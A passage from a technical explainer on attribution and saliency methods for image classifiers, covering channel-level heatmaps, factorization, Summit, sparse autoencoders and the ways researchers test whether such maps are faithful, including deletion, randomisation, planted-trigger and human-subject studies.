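Heatmaps for 528 channels would still be too much to read, so a user normally starts with the top-ranked channels. This brings back the ranking's weakness, because the user may never look at the heatmap of a channel whose contributions cancel.

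### Channels that contribute in the background

Dreyer and colleagues used the same technique to find channels that contribute outside the object. For each channel, they measured the share of its positive attribution that fell outside the object's outline or box. To test these shares, they altered picture backgrounds with noise or flat colours and checked how much the channel's relevance changed.

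| Where they measured the share | Correlation with the effect of altering the background | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel heatmap for the channel | 0.55–0.80 | 0.17 |
| Channel's relevance at each hidden position | 0.53–0.71 | 0.20 |
| Channel's activation at each hidden position | 0.50–0.71 | 0.40 |

Tracing relevance all the way to the pixels was only slightly better than stopping at the hidden layer. Activations were much worse because they greatly overestimated how much the networks used the background. For example, a channel for giraffe skin was active on every giraffe in a picture, even when the researchers were explaining the detection of just one.

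In YOLOv6, channels for dogs contributed to the detection of frisbees. When the researchers painted the dog out of one picture, the network no longer detected the frisbee. Setting the dog channels to zero lowered the frisbee score by about 6% in pictures that contained a dog and did not significantly change it in pictures without one. A heatmap alone might show a bright area over the dog, but not whether the network had used the dog itself or something near it.

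### The leading channel in each region

Achtibat and colleagues also combined the separate heatmaps into one picture, which they call a *concept atlas*. They divided the photograph into regions of similar neighbouring pixels, added up each channel's relevance within each region, and labelled the region with the channel that had the largest total. A second set of labels shows the channel with the second-largest total.

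For the northern flicker, "red spot" and "black eyes" were the most relevant channels at the head, and the two "dots" channels covered most of the upper body. "Red spot" was also the second most relevant channel at the tail, where the bird has a red stripe. So the network used the same detector in two places, which a ranking of channels could not have shown.

The atlas is easy to read because it shows only the top one or two channels in each region. If three channels contribute 2.1, 2.0 and 1.9 to a region, the label shows the first, which accounts for only 35% of the total. The region then looks the same as one where a single channel contributed everything. Varying the strength of each label's colour with the leading channel's share would show the difference.

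One can also start from a region and rank the channels inside it. In a photograph of a safe, a VGG-16's heatmap highlighted a horizontal band that contained a watermark. The most relevant channels in the band seemed to respond to white strokes, and the photographs in which they contributed most showed that the network used them to detect written characters. Switching off the 20 most relevant channels one after another showed that they helped the network recognise this safe but weren't decisive.

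One of these channels also contributed to the classes "whistle", "mop" and "screw", because many of the training photographs for those classes had similar watermarks. But it contributed to "puma" through the animal's whiskers and to "spider web" through the web itself. Removing the channel to stop the network from relying on watermarks could therefore harm its recognition of pumas. Separating the two uses requires knowing both the channel and the position.

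### Grouping units that act together

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* shortens the table by grouping units. Many channels and positions are active together, so it makes sense to treat them as one thing, and others are hardly active at all. The article lays out a layer as a table with a row for each position and a column for each channel, and then approximates the table as a sum of a few rank-one tables:

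activation of channel k at position p ≈ Σ_g m_g(p) × c_g(k)

Each group *g* has a position map *m*, which gives the group's strength at every position, and a channel profile *c*, which gives the weight of every channel. An algorithm adjusts the maps and profiles to minimize the sum of the squared errors. The article uses *non-negative matrix factorization*, which allows no negative numbers in the maps or profiles.

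At layer 4d, each group has 196 numbers in its map and 528 in its profile, so six groups would need 4,344 numbers, about 4% of the full table. Software can draw each map as a heatmap and each profile as a synthetic picture, which would give the reader a manageable display of six heatmaps and six pictures. The display would also keep some of the information that the separate sums lose. For example, two groups are enough to distinguish the small table with an ear on the head from the one with an ear on the back, whose sums were identical.

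Singular value decomposition can fit a table more closely with the same number of groups, but it allows negative numbers. One group can then describe the whole dog, while another adds activation at the head and subtracts it from the back. A reader would have to combine the two to learn what the network detected at either place. With non-negative factorization, groups can only add to each other. Olah and colleagues found that the resulting groups seemed more independent and meaningful, though they reported this as their experience, not a measurement.

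Any small number of groups leaves something out. Squaring the errors makes missing an activation of 10 count a hundred times as much as missing an activation of 1, so the groups mostly describe strong activations. A weak activation with a large gradient could determine the class without appearing in any group. The number of groups is also a choice. With too few, ears and fur may merge into one "dog" group, and with too many, the reader again has a long list to read.

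### Activations, gradients or attributions

The algorithm can also factorize other tables, depending on the purpose. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* recommends factorizing the activations to show what the network detected, the gradients to show what would change its behaviour, and the attributions to show what caused its present behaviour.

Suppose a photograph shows a dog on a lawn with its snout hidden behind a toy. Three channels have these values, each at a different position:

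| Channel | Activation | Gradient for "Labrador retriever" | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grass | 10 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| Ear | 4 | 1.5 | 6 |
| Snout | 0 | 2 | 0 |

With only one group, fitting the activations gives grass, fitting the attributions gives the ear, and fitting the gradients gives the snout. The snout channel isn't active, but the score would rise if the network detected a snout there. None of the three is wrong, but the grass group doesn't explain the class.

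The article's own display applies non-negative factorization to activations, which is suitable because GoogLeNet's activations are never negative. Gradients and attributions can be negative, but attributions could still be factorized by giving each channel two columns, one for its positive attributions and one for the absolute values of its negative ones. Six groups would then need 7,512 numbers.

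A group fitted to activations can still have an attribution, which is the sum of its activations times their gradients. But positive and negative terms can cancel in this sum too. In the zebra example, the zebra's stripes and the fence's stripes activate the same channel, so their opposite contributions can easily end up in one group.

Olah and colleagues had a partial solution, which they developed to make the groups in neighbouring layers fit together. Before factorizing a layer, they split each activation according to how strongly it affects each group in the later layer. If the zebra's stripes feed a "zebra" group and the fence's stripes feed a "fence" group, the factorization tends to separate the two sets of stripes. They weren't confident that this was the best method and thought a better one might replace it.

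### Why groups don't carry over to the next photograph

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* computes new groups for every photograph and warns against reusing them for others. The position maps can't be reused because a dog in another photograph will be in a different place. The channel profiles may not fit either, since they depend on what happened to appear together in the original photograph.

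Suppose a dog wears a collar, and the network detects an ear with an activation of 4 and a collar with an activation of 2 at the same position. The factorization has no reason to separate them, so it produces a group with a profile of 4 for ear and 2 for collar. In the next photograph, a collar lies on a table with no dog nearby:

| | Ear | Collar |
|---|---|---|
| Actual activations in the second photograph | 0 | 3 |
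| Best fit with the group from the first | 1.2 | 0.6 |

The old group describes the position as mostly ear, although the network detected no ear there.

Computing new groups for each photograph avoids this error but makes photographs hard to compare. The third group in one photograph is unrelated to the third group in another, so nobody can count how often the network relied on a given group or check whether it did so for every photograph in a class.

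### Pooling all the pictures of a class

Summit (Hohman, Park and colleagues, 2019) is an interactive tool, built for GoogLeNet, that summarises a whole class instead of one picture. For each picture in the class, it takes each channel's largest activation over all positions and keeps the strongest channels in each layer until they hold 3% of the layer's total. It then counts how many pictures each channel was kept for.

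It also measures how a channel in one layer affects a channel in the next, by running the later channel's detector on the earlier channel alone and taking the largest result over all positions. For each later channel, it keeps the links to the five earlier channels with the largest results. An algorithm originally designed to rank web pages then selects the most important channels and links for the class, in about 30 seconds. The reader sees a graph in which synthetic pictures and example photographs illustrate the channels.

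For the tench, a kind of fish, the graph included a channel for hands holding a fish, with links from channels for scales, people and fish. This suggests the network learned to associate tench with people holding them. Such an association is hard to notice by looking at one photograph at a time, because the hands might be peculiar to that photograph.

However, Summit measures which channels are active, not which ones raise the class score. Hohman and colleagues say the tench prediction depends on the hands channel, but a channel can be active in every picture of a class without affecting the prediction. To support the claim, they would need to remove the channel, or at least multiply its activations by their gradients. Because Summit keeps only the largest results, its graph also rarely includes links through which one channel suppresses another.

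Summit doesn't keep positions either. It shows that the hands channel is usually active for a tench, but not whether the activation lies on a hand, on the fish or on something else. Summit takes each channel's largest activation, so a channel with a value of 9 at one position counts for more than a channel with a value of 4 at fifty. Hohman and colleagues chose the maximum because they wanted to know how strongly a feature appears, not in how many places. The maximum works well for an ear but less well for grass or fur.

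Pooling can also hide the different ways a network reaches the same answer. If the network recognises half of the tench photographs by the hands and half by the scales, the graph includes both and looks as if the network combines them. CODEC, which looks for groups of channels that contribute on the same photographs, can separate the two, but it also discards positions first.

### A dictionary shared by all pictures

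A sparse autoencoder can describe many pictures with the same groups and still keep the positions. It learns one list of channel profiles, or *features*, for a whole collection of pictures, then describes each new picture using only the strength of each feature at each position.

Kim and colleagues trained one autoencoder for each layer of CLIP, using 500 million image patches. Each autoencoder learned by reducing the sum of two quantities:

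Σ (activation − rebuilt activation)² + λ × Σ (feature strengths)

The first term is small when the features reconstruct the activations accurately, and the second is small when few features are active. Raising λ leaves fewer active features to read but makes the reconstruction less accurate.

A feature found this way has the same profile in every picture, so one can count how often it appears and collect examples of it. One feature in layer 20 was strongest in scenes with armoured knights. Tracing it back to the pixels showed that it responded mainly to the metal of the armour.

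To show how the features contributed to a class, one can replace the channels in the attribution table with features:

attribution of feature f at p = strength of f at p × Σₖ (weight of channel k in f) × ∂S/∂aₖ(p)

Most cells of the new table are zero, but the rest can still be too many to read. If each of 196 positions had 20 active features, one class would have 3,920 attributions, nearly as many numbers as in six groups from matrix factorization. The reader could also have hundreds of different features to interpret, compared with only six pictures for the six groups.

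The features also miss whatever the autoencoder fails to rebuild. Suppose two channels at one position have these values:

| | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Total attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 5 | 3 | |
| Rebuilt activation | 4.8 | 2 | |
| Gradient | 1 | 2 | |
| Attribution | 5 | 6 | 11 |
| Attribution of the rebuilt part | 4.8 | 4 | 8.8 |

The autoencoder's squared reconstruction error is only 3% of the total squared size of the activations, but its features leave out 20% of the attribution. The autoencoder was trained to reconstruct activations, which did not reward extra accuracy where the gradient is large. A display should therefore show the attribution of the reconstruction error next to the features.

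Keeping the positions is also less useful in CLIP than it would be in GoogLeNet, because a feature can be active far from the pixels that drove it, as the "Despair" feature was. A table of positions and features would correctly show where the network stored the feature, but the reader would also need a pixel map to find those pixels.

Some features have no position because they belong to the class token. Kim and colleagues found one that responds to green images and traced its evidence to green areas all over the scene. A heatmap of positions has no cell for such a feature, so a complete display would have to list the class token's features separately, each with its own pixel map.

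## How can anyone check that the scores are true of the network?

A display could include every position, channel and class and still be wrong about the network. Researchers call an attribution *faithful* if it matches what the network used. Nobody has a list of correct attributions for a trained network, so faithfulness is hard to measure and the available tests are indirect. They compare the map with the object in the picture, alter the network, alter the picture, or use a network for which part of the right answer is known.

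### Why overlap with the object isn't enough

The easiest test is to check how much of the map falls on the object. Many photo collections come with outlines or boxes, but, as Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues point out, these mark where the object is, and the network's evidence may lie elsewhere. Suppose a frisbee score of 10 is made up of 6 from the frisbee and 4 from a dog beside it. A correct map puts 60% of its total on the frisbee, so it does worse on this test than a map that wrongly leaves out the dog and puts 100% there. This can happen in practice, since the YOLOv6 detector did use dogs to find frisbees.

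A map can also overlap with the object for reasons unrelated to the network. Objects are often near the centre of a photograph, so a map that always showed a bright blob in the middle would score fairly well.

A map that looks right to a doctor may still be inaccurate about what the network relies on. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) compares seven kinds of map for a network that classifies breast MRI scans. In its example of a malignant scan, every method designed to explain a particular class highlighted the lesion. But when the researchers removed the highlighted parts of the test scans, some methods predicted the effect on the network much better than others.

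### Randomising the network's weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed that a map that explains what a network has learned should at least change if the network loses it. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting at the class scores and working back towards the input, and compared the maps before and after. In a second test, they shuffled the labels of the training pictures, trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

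Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed, but guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients at every ReLU during the backward pass, failed. Its maps hardly changed when all the weights were random, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, which doesn't use the network.

In the maps from integrated gradients and input times gradient, the bird in one picture was still recognisable after several blocks of layers had random weights. The ranking of pixels by absolute value also stayed similar, but the signs became unrelated to the original ones almost immediately. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues, 2021) found that multiplying by the input carries the picture's structure into the map whatever the weights are.

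The same should be true of activation times gradient at a hidden layer, because randomising the layers above it leaves its activations unchanged. For example:

| | Activation | Trained gradient | Attribution | Random gradient | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 10 | 2 | 20 | −1.5 | −15 |
| Back | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Background | 0 | 1 | 0 | −2 | 0 |

A map of absolute values ranks the three positions the same way in both cases, although the head now counts against the class.

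Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, argue that a faithful map should stay partly the same when the upper layers are randomised. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no classifier on top of them can use it, whether its weights are trained or random, so a correct map leaves the lake blank in both cases. Some networks, such as ResNet-34, also have connections that copy activations past a layer. Randomising a single layer of ResNet-34 left the class scores strongly correlated with the originals, so the map should have stayed similar too.

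They also showed that the test rewards noise. Part of a common measure of similarity between two maps, A and B, is

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_AB is the covariance of the maps, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. Two maps of unrelated noise have a covariance of about zero, so this part is close to zero, which counts as an excellent result. A method that ignored the network and drew new noise each time would therefore pass. Guided backpropagation did badly on the randomisation test, yet it predicted the effect of hiding parts of a picture better than plain gradients did.

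The choice of pictures also affects the result. When a picture shows a single digit, a trained network and a random one both have little else to respond to. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, joined pairs of photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object from one group of classes. Guided backpropagation had failed this kind of test before, but it passed on these pictures. In their examples, it highlighted just the espresso for the trained network and both objects for a random one.

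*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024) proposes two fixes. One uses sampling to reduce the influence of noise, and the other avoids the biased similarity measures.

The original test can still catch a method whose maps never change, whatever the task. It can't rank the methods that pass, because a bigger change doesn't mean a more faithful map. It is more informative to compare methods that start from the same activations, such as LayerCAM and HiResCAM. LayerCAM's maps changed far less than HiResCAM's after randomisation, which is a warning sign about LayerCAM.

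### Deleting and inserting the highest-scored parts

*Deletion* hides parts of a picture, from highest score to lowest, and records the class probability at each step. If the map is good, the probability should fall early, so a low average probability is better. *Insertion* starts with an empty picture and restores the parts in the same order, so a high average is better. Neither test needs an outline of the object, and both measure how the network behaves.

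The hidden pixels have to be replaced with something, such as a black square. A network trained on ordinary photographs was probably never trained on one with black squares in it. If the probability falls, the hidden part may have mattered, or the altered picture may be too unlike the training photographs.

Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, compared methods on a ResNet-50 using fills such as zeros, noise and local averages. The methods' ranking on the deletion test changed greatly with the fill. They proved that this can happen even if the class score is a weighted sum of the pixels. Suppose two pixels have values of 1 and 6 and weights of 3 and 1. Setting each to zero lowers the score by 3 and 6 respectively, so the second pixel matters more. Adding 0.5 to each changes the score by 1.5 and 0.5, so the first matters more. The zero fill favours input times gradient,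 and added noise favours the plain gradient. The two rankings measure different things, so neither is a mistake.

Insertion gave steadier rankings, but 80% of its score came from pictures very unlike the ones the network normally receives. Picard's team thinks insertion mostly rewards methods that quickly make the picture look normal again. They also found that the fills that removed information best made the pictures strangest. Most fills contained misleading evidence, since the network assigned a class with high confidence even when the fill covered the whole picture.

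In the breast MRI study, the fill determined whether the test could distinguish good maps from random ones. These are the deletion scores, with lower numbers better:

| Fill | Random order | Grad-CAM | HiResCAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.355 | 0.347 | 0.358 |
| Lowest value in the scan | 0.476 | 0.323 | 0.388 |
| White | 0.409 | 0.332 | 0.383 |
| No fill, patch left out of the attention step | 0.512 | 0.336 | 0.417 |

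When black replaced the hidden patches, both methods were about as good as hiding patches at random. Vision transformers can skip a patch instead of replacing it, as in the last row. Poolpol and colleagues consider this the most principled option.

Grad-CAM beat HiResCAM in every row. The proof that HiResCAM is exact applies only to networks with a single linear layer after the last grid, so this result doesn't contradict it. The result does show that HiResCAM isn't automatically the more faithful method in other networks, but it comes from one network that classified only 57% of the test scans correctly.

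The review *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) found that deletion, insertion and two related tests usually disagreed about which methods were best. One of these two, ROAR, retrains the network on pictures with the holes in them, so that the holes are no longer unfamiliar. But this produces a different network for each method, and the retrained network can learn to identify a dog from the shape of the hole.

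Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024) avoided both problems in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*. They trained the network a little further on pictures, half of which had one randomly chosen patch blanked out. They then blanked each patch of a test picture in turn and checked whether the patches with the highest attributions caused the largest falls in the class score. They tested all the methods on the same network, and the randomly blanked patches gave no clue about the class.

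The extra training hardly changed ResNet-50's accuracy on complete pictures (76.1% to 76.9%), but it raised accuracy with the most damaging patch blanked out from 41.9% to 54.0%. So part of the accuracy lost in ordinary deletion tests probably comes from the unfamiliar blank patch, not the missing information.

Hesse's team compared 23 methods and found that attributions often did better with their signs than as absolute values, which is a reason to be careful with maps that use absolute values to avoid cancellation. The test is limited because it describes the network after the extra training, and because it removes only one patch at a time, so it can miss evidence that appears in two places.

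### Networks with a known answer

Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, started from an existing test that joins four pictures of different classes into a grid. A method scores well if most of its positive attribution for a class falls on the picture of that class. But two of the pictures may show different breeds of dog, and the network may use features of both dogs for either breed. A map that highlights both dogs could correctly show what the network used and still get a lower score.

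They removed this uncertainty by changing the network so that each picture had its own final classifier, with no connections from the other three. Any attribution to those three pictures must then be wrong. They also put two pictures of the same class in opposite corners. Grad-CAM highlighted both, although only one could affect the score. It failed in the same way in the experiment with a blind region.

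Integrated gradients and activation times gradient were nearly perfect on this test, but it is an easy one for them. The gradient with respect to a disconnected picture is exactly zero, so these methods can't give it any attribution. The test checks whether a method gives attribution to a picture that can't affect the output, but not whether it divides the attribution correctly within the connected picture.

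Rao's team also found that many comparisons between methods are unfair. People usually apply Grad-CAM to the last grid and integrated gradients to the pixels, so Grad-CAM has far less of the network to explain. On the ordinary grids of pictures, gradient methods applied to the pixels put positive attribution on the wrong pictures nearly as often as on the right one. Applied to the last grid, integrated gradients and activation times gradient located the right picture about as well as Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM did very badly at early layers. If Grad-CAM does better than integrated gradients in a study, the reason may only be that late layers are easier to explain than pixels.

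The effect of blurring the pixel maps also depended on the network's design. It improved both input times gradient and integrated gradients on VGG11, but only integrated gradients on ResNet18. Rao's team suspected that the cause was batch normalisation, which centres activations on zero and so scrambles the signs of the contributions. On a VGG11 with batch normalisation, blurring no longer reliably improved input times gradient.

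### Planted triggers

Another check is to build a known answer into the network. In 2023, Casper and colleagues tested 16 methods on networks with a hidden trigger, a small pattern that makes the network assign a particular class to any image containing it. A correct map should highlight the trigger, so they measured the average difference between each map and an ideal one, with 1 at every pixel of the trigger and 0 elsewhere.

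Most methods usually beat an edge detector, but all except occlusion were almost always worse than a completely blank map. Occlusion covers one part of the picture at a time and measures the change in the output.

A map can have a larger total error than a blank map and still show clearly where the trigger is. Suppose a picture has 10,000 pixels, the trigger covers 100 of them, and the correct map is 1 on the trigger and 0 elsewhere. A blank map is wrong by 1 at each trigger pixel, so its total error is 100. A map with 1 on the trigger and 0.02 everywhere else has an error of 9,900 × 0.02, or 198, although its trigger is fifty times brighter than the background and easy to see. A map that marked only one pixel of the trigger would have an error of 99, which is lower than the blank map's.

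The result shows that most of these maps spread a lot of attribution over irrelevant pixels, but not that people would fail to find the trigger. A planted trigger may also be easier or harder to detect than the cues a network learns in ordinary training.

### The network and the question matter

Recent studies give little reason to expect one method to perform best everywhere. Jia, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, tested four networks that classify defects on silicon wafers. They paired each network with a method that suits its design and replaced the highlighted parts of the image with zeros. A vision transformer explained by its attention weights had a deletion score of 0.211, while the other three networks, explained by Grad-CAM, scored between 0.432 and 0.525. When they blurred the highlighted parts instead, the order reversed.

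They then applied the random-masking method RISE to all four networks. The deletion scores all fell to about 0.1, better than with any of the specialised methods. So the original gap seems to have come mainly from the explanation methods. RISE may have an advantage, though, because it finds important regions by masking and the test also masks them.

The ranking can also depend on whether a map is meant to explain one class or to show what matters to the network in general. Poolpol's team made a second version of each map that combined all the classes, using the absolute values of the gradients. Grad-CAM's deletion score worsened from 0.336 to 0.475, while HiResCAM's barely changed, from 0.417 to 0.421, so Grad-CAM went from ahead of HiResCAM to behind it.

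In *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2026), Elisha, Cohen and colleagues argue that "Why husky?" and "Why husky and not Shih-tzu?" need different tests. For the second question, they remove the regions that a map marks as favouring one class over the other, then measure the gap between the two classes' probabilities. A test like this would also have suited the contrastive method CASE. Elisha's team found similar trends when they filled the removed regions with black, blur or noise, so the choice of fill doesn't change the result of every comparison.

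Almost all these tests check where a map places attribution. The most direct way to check channel scores is to remove the channels, as CODEC's designers did. Removal tests can't determine how to split credit between units that have an effect only together, because that split depends on the chosen path.

### Do people learn anything true?

Even a faithful map can mislead a reader, so some researchers test people instead of maps. Achtibat and colleagues recruited 25 people per explanation method for their black-border study through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Overall, participants were right 81% of the time with explanations that separated the channels, 64% with Grad-CAM and 52% with integrated gradients.

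The participants knew which flaw to look for, so the study doesn't show that they would have found it themselves. The comparison between Grad-CAM and integrated gradients also has the problem that Rao's team identified, because Grad-CAM explained the last grid and integrated gradients explained the pixels.

Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020), in *One Explanation is Not Enough*, tested whether people could predict a network's behaviour. They argued that a single heatmap can't show when a network has several ways to recognise an object, such as identifying a goldfinch from either its head or its wing alone. They divided each picture into 49 patches and searched for small sets of patches that kept at least 90% of the original class probability. For 80% of the pictures, ten patches or fewer were enough. Pictures often had several such sets, averaging about two even when the sets couldn't share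 patches.

Their display, a *structured attention graph*, starts with up to three of these sets and then shows how the probability falls as patches are removed one at a time. In the main study, 60 engineering students each answered ten questions. Each showed two versions of a picture with different parts hidden, and the student had to choose the one the network would be more likely to put in the original class.

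| Explanation | Average correct out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Structured attention graph | 8.6 |
| I-GOS, a pixel-mask method | 5.4 |
| Grad-CAM | 5.3 |

With the two heatmaps, the students did barely better than guessing, and they were about as confident when wrong as when right. With the graphs, they were less confident about their wrong answers and took longer.

The comparison favours the graphs, because the questions are about partly hidden pictures and the graphs show the network's probability for such pictures. Still, many people would expect a heatmap to help them predict what happens when part of a picture disappears. Another 40 students used either graphs without the interactive highlighting or only the starting sets. Both groups scored lower than those with the full display, so the layout mattered as well as the information.

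Several newer studies test whether explanations seem clear to people. In *FaCT* (2025), 38 people judged features from early and late hidden layers, with and without maps showing which part of each example picture mattered. *ConEx* (2026) had 58 people match a highlighted feature to one of five candidates and describe it in a word or two. These tasks can show whether people agree on what a feature means, but people can agree on a wrong label. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students rated whether a map was sufficient and whether they trusted the network's answer. Such ratings are weak evidence of understanding, since the people who saw integrated gradients in Achtibat's study were the most confident but did about as well as guessing.

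The task in *VisionLogic* (2025) is a better test of whether people learn something true about the network. Participants study pictures with explanations and the network's predictions, then predict its answers for new pictures without explanations. A control group never sees the explanations, so comparing the groups can show what people learn from the explanations rather than from the examples alone.

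### The sceptics' case and the reply

For sceptics, a more basic problem than poor test scores is that a saliency map describes the network's response to one picture, so it may reveal little about how the network will behave on a different kind of picture. Researchers can often find out whether a network relies on a misleading cue by comparing its answers on pictures with and without that cue. On this view, they should have to show that maps reveal something they would miss by studying the network's mistakes carefully.

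Defenders can blame many of the bad results on flawed tests, but those flaws don't show that the methods work. Binder's team showed that noise can pass the randomisation test, and a useful map can score worse than a blank one in the test with planted triggers. The students using Grad-CAM, however, did little better than guess on an ordinary, practical task.

The stronger reply is that maps have helped people find real faults. Grad-CAM maps led Selvaraju's team to suspect that their classifier of doctors and nurses was relying on gender, and retraining it on more balanced pictures made it more accurate. Comparing the network's accuracy on men and women would have exposed the same bias, but someone first has to think of making that comparison, and in this case the team got the idea from the maps.
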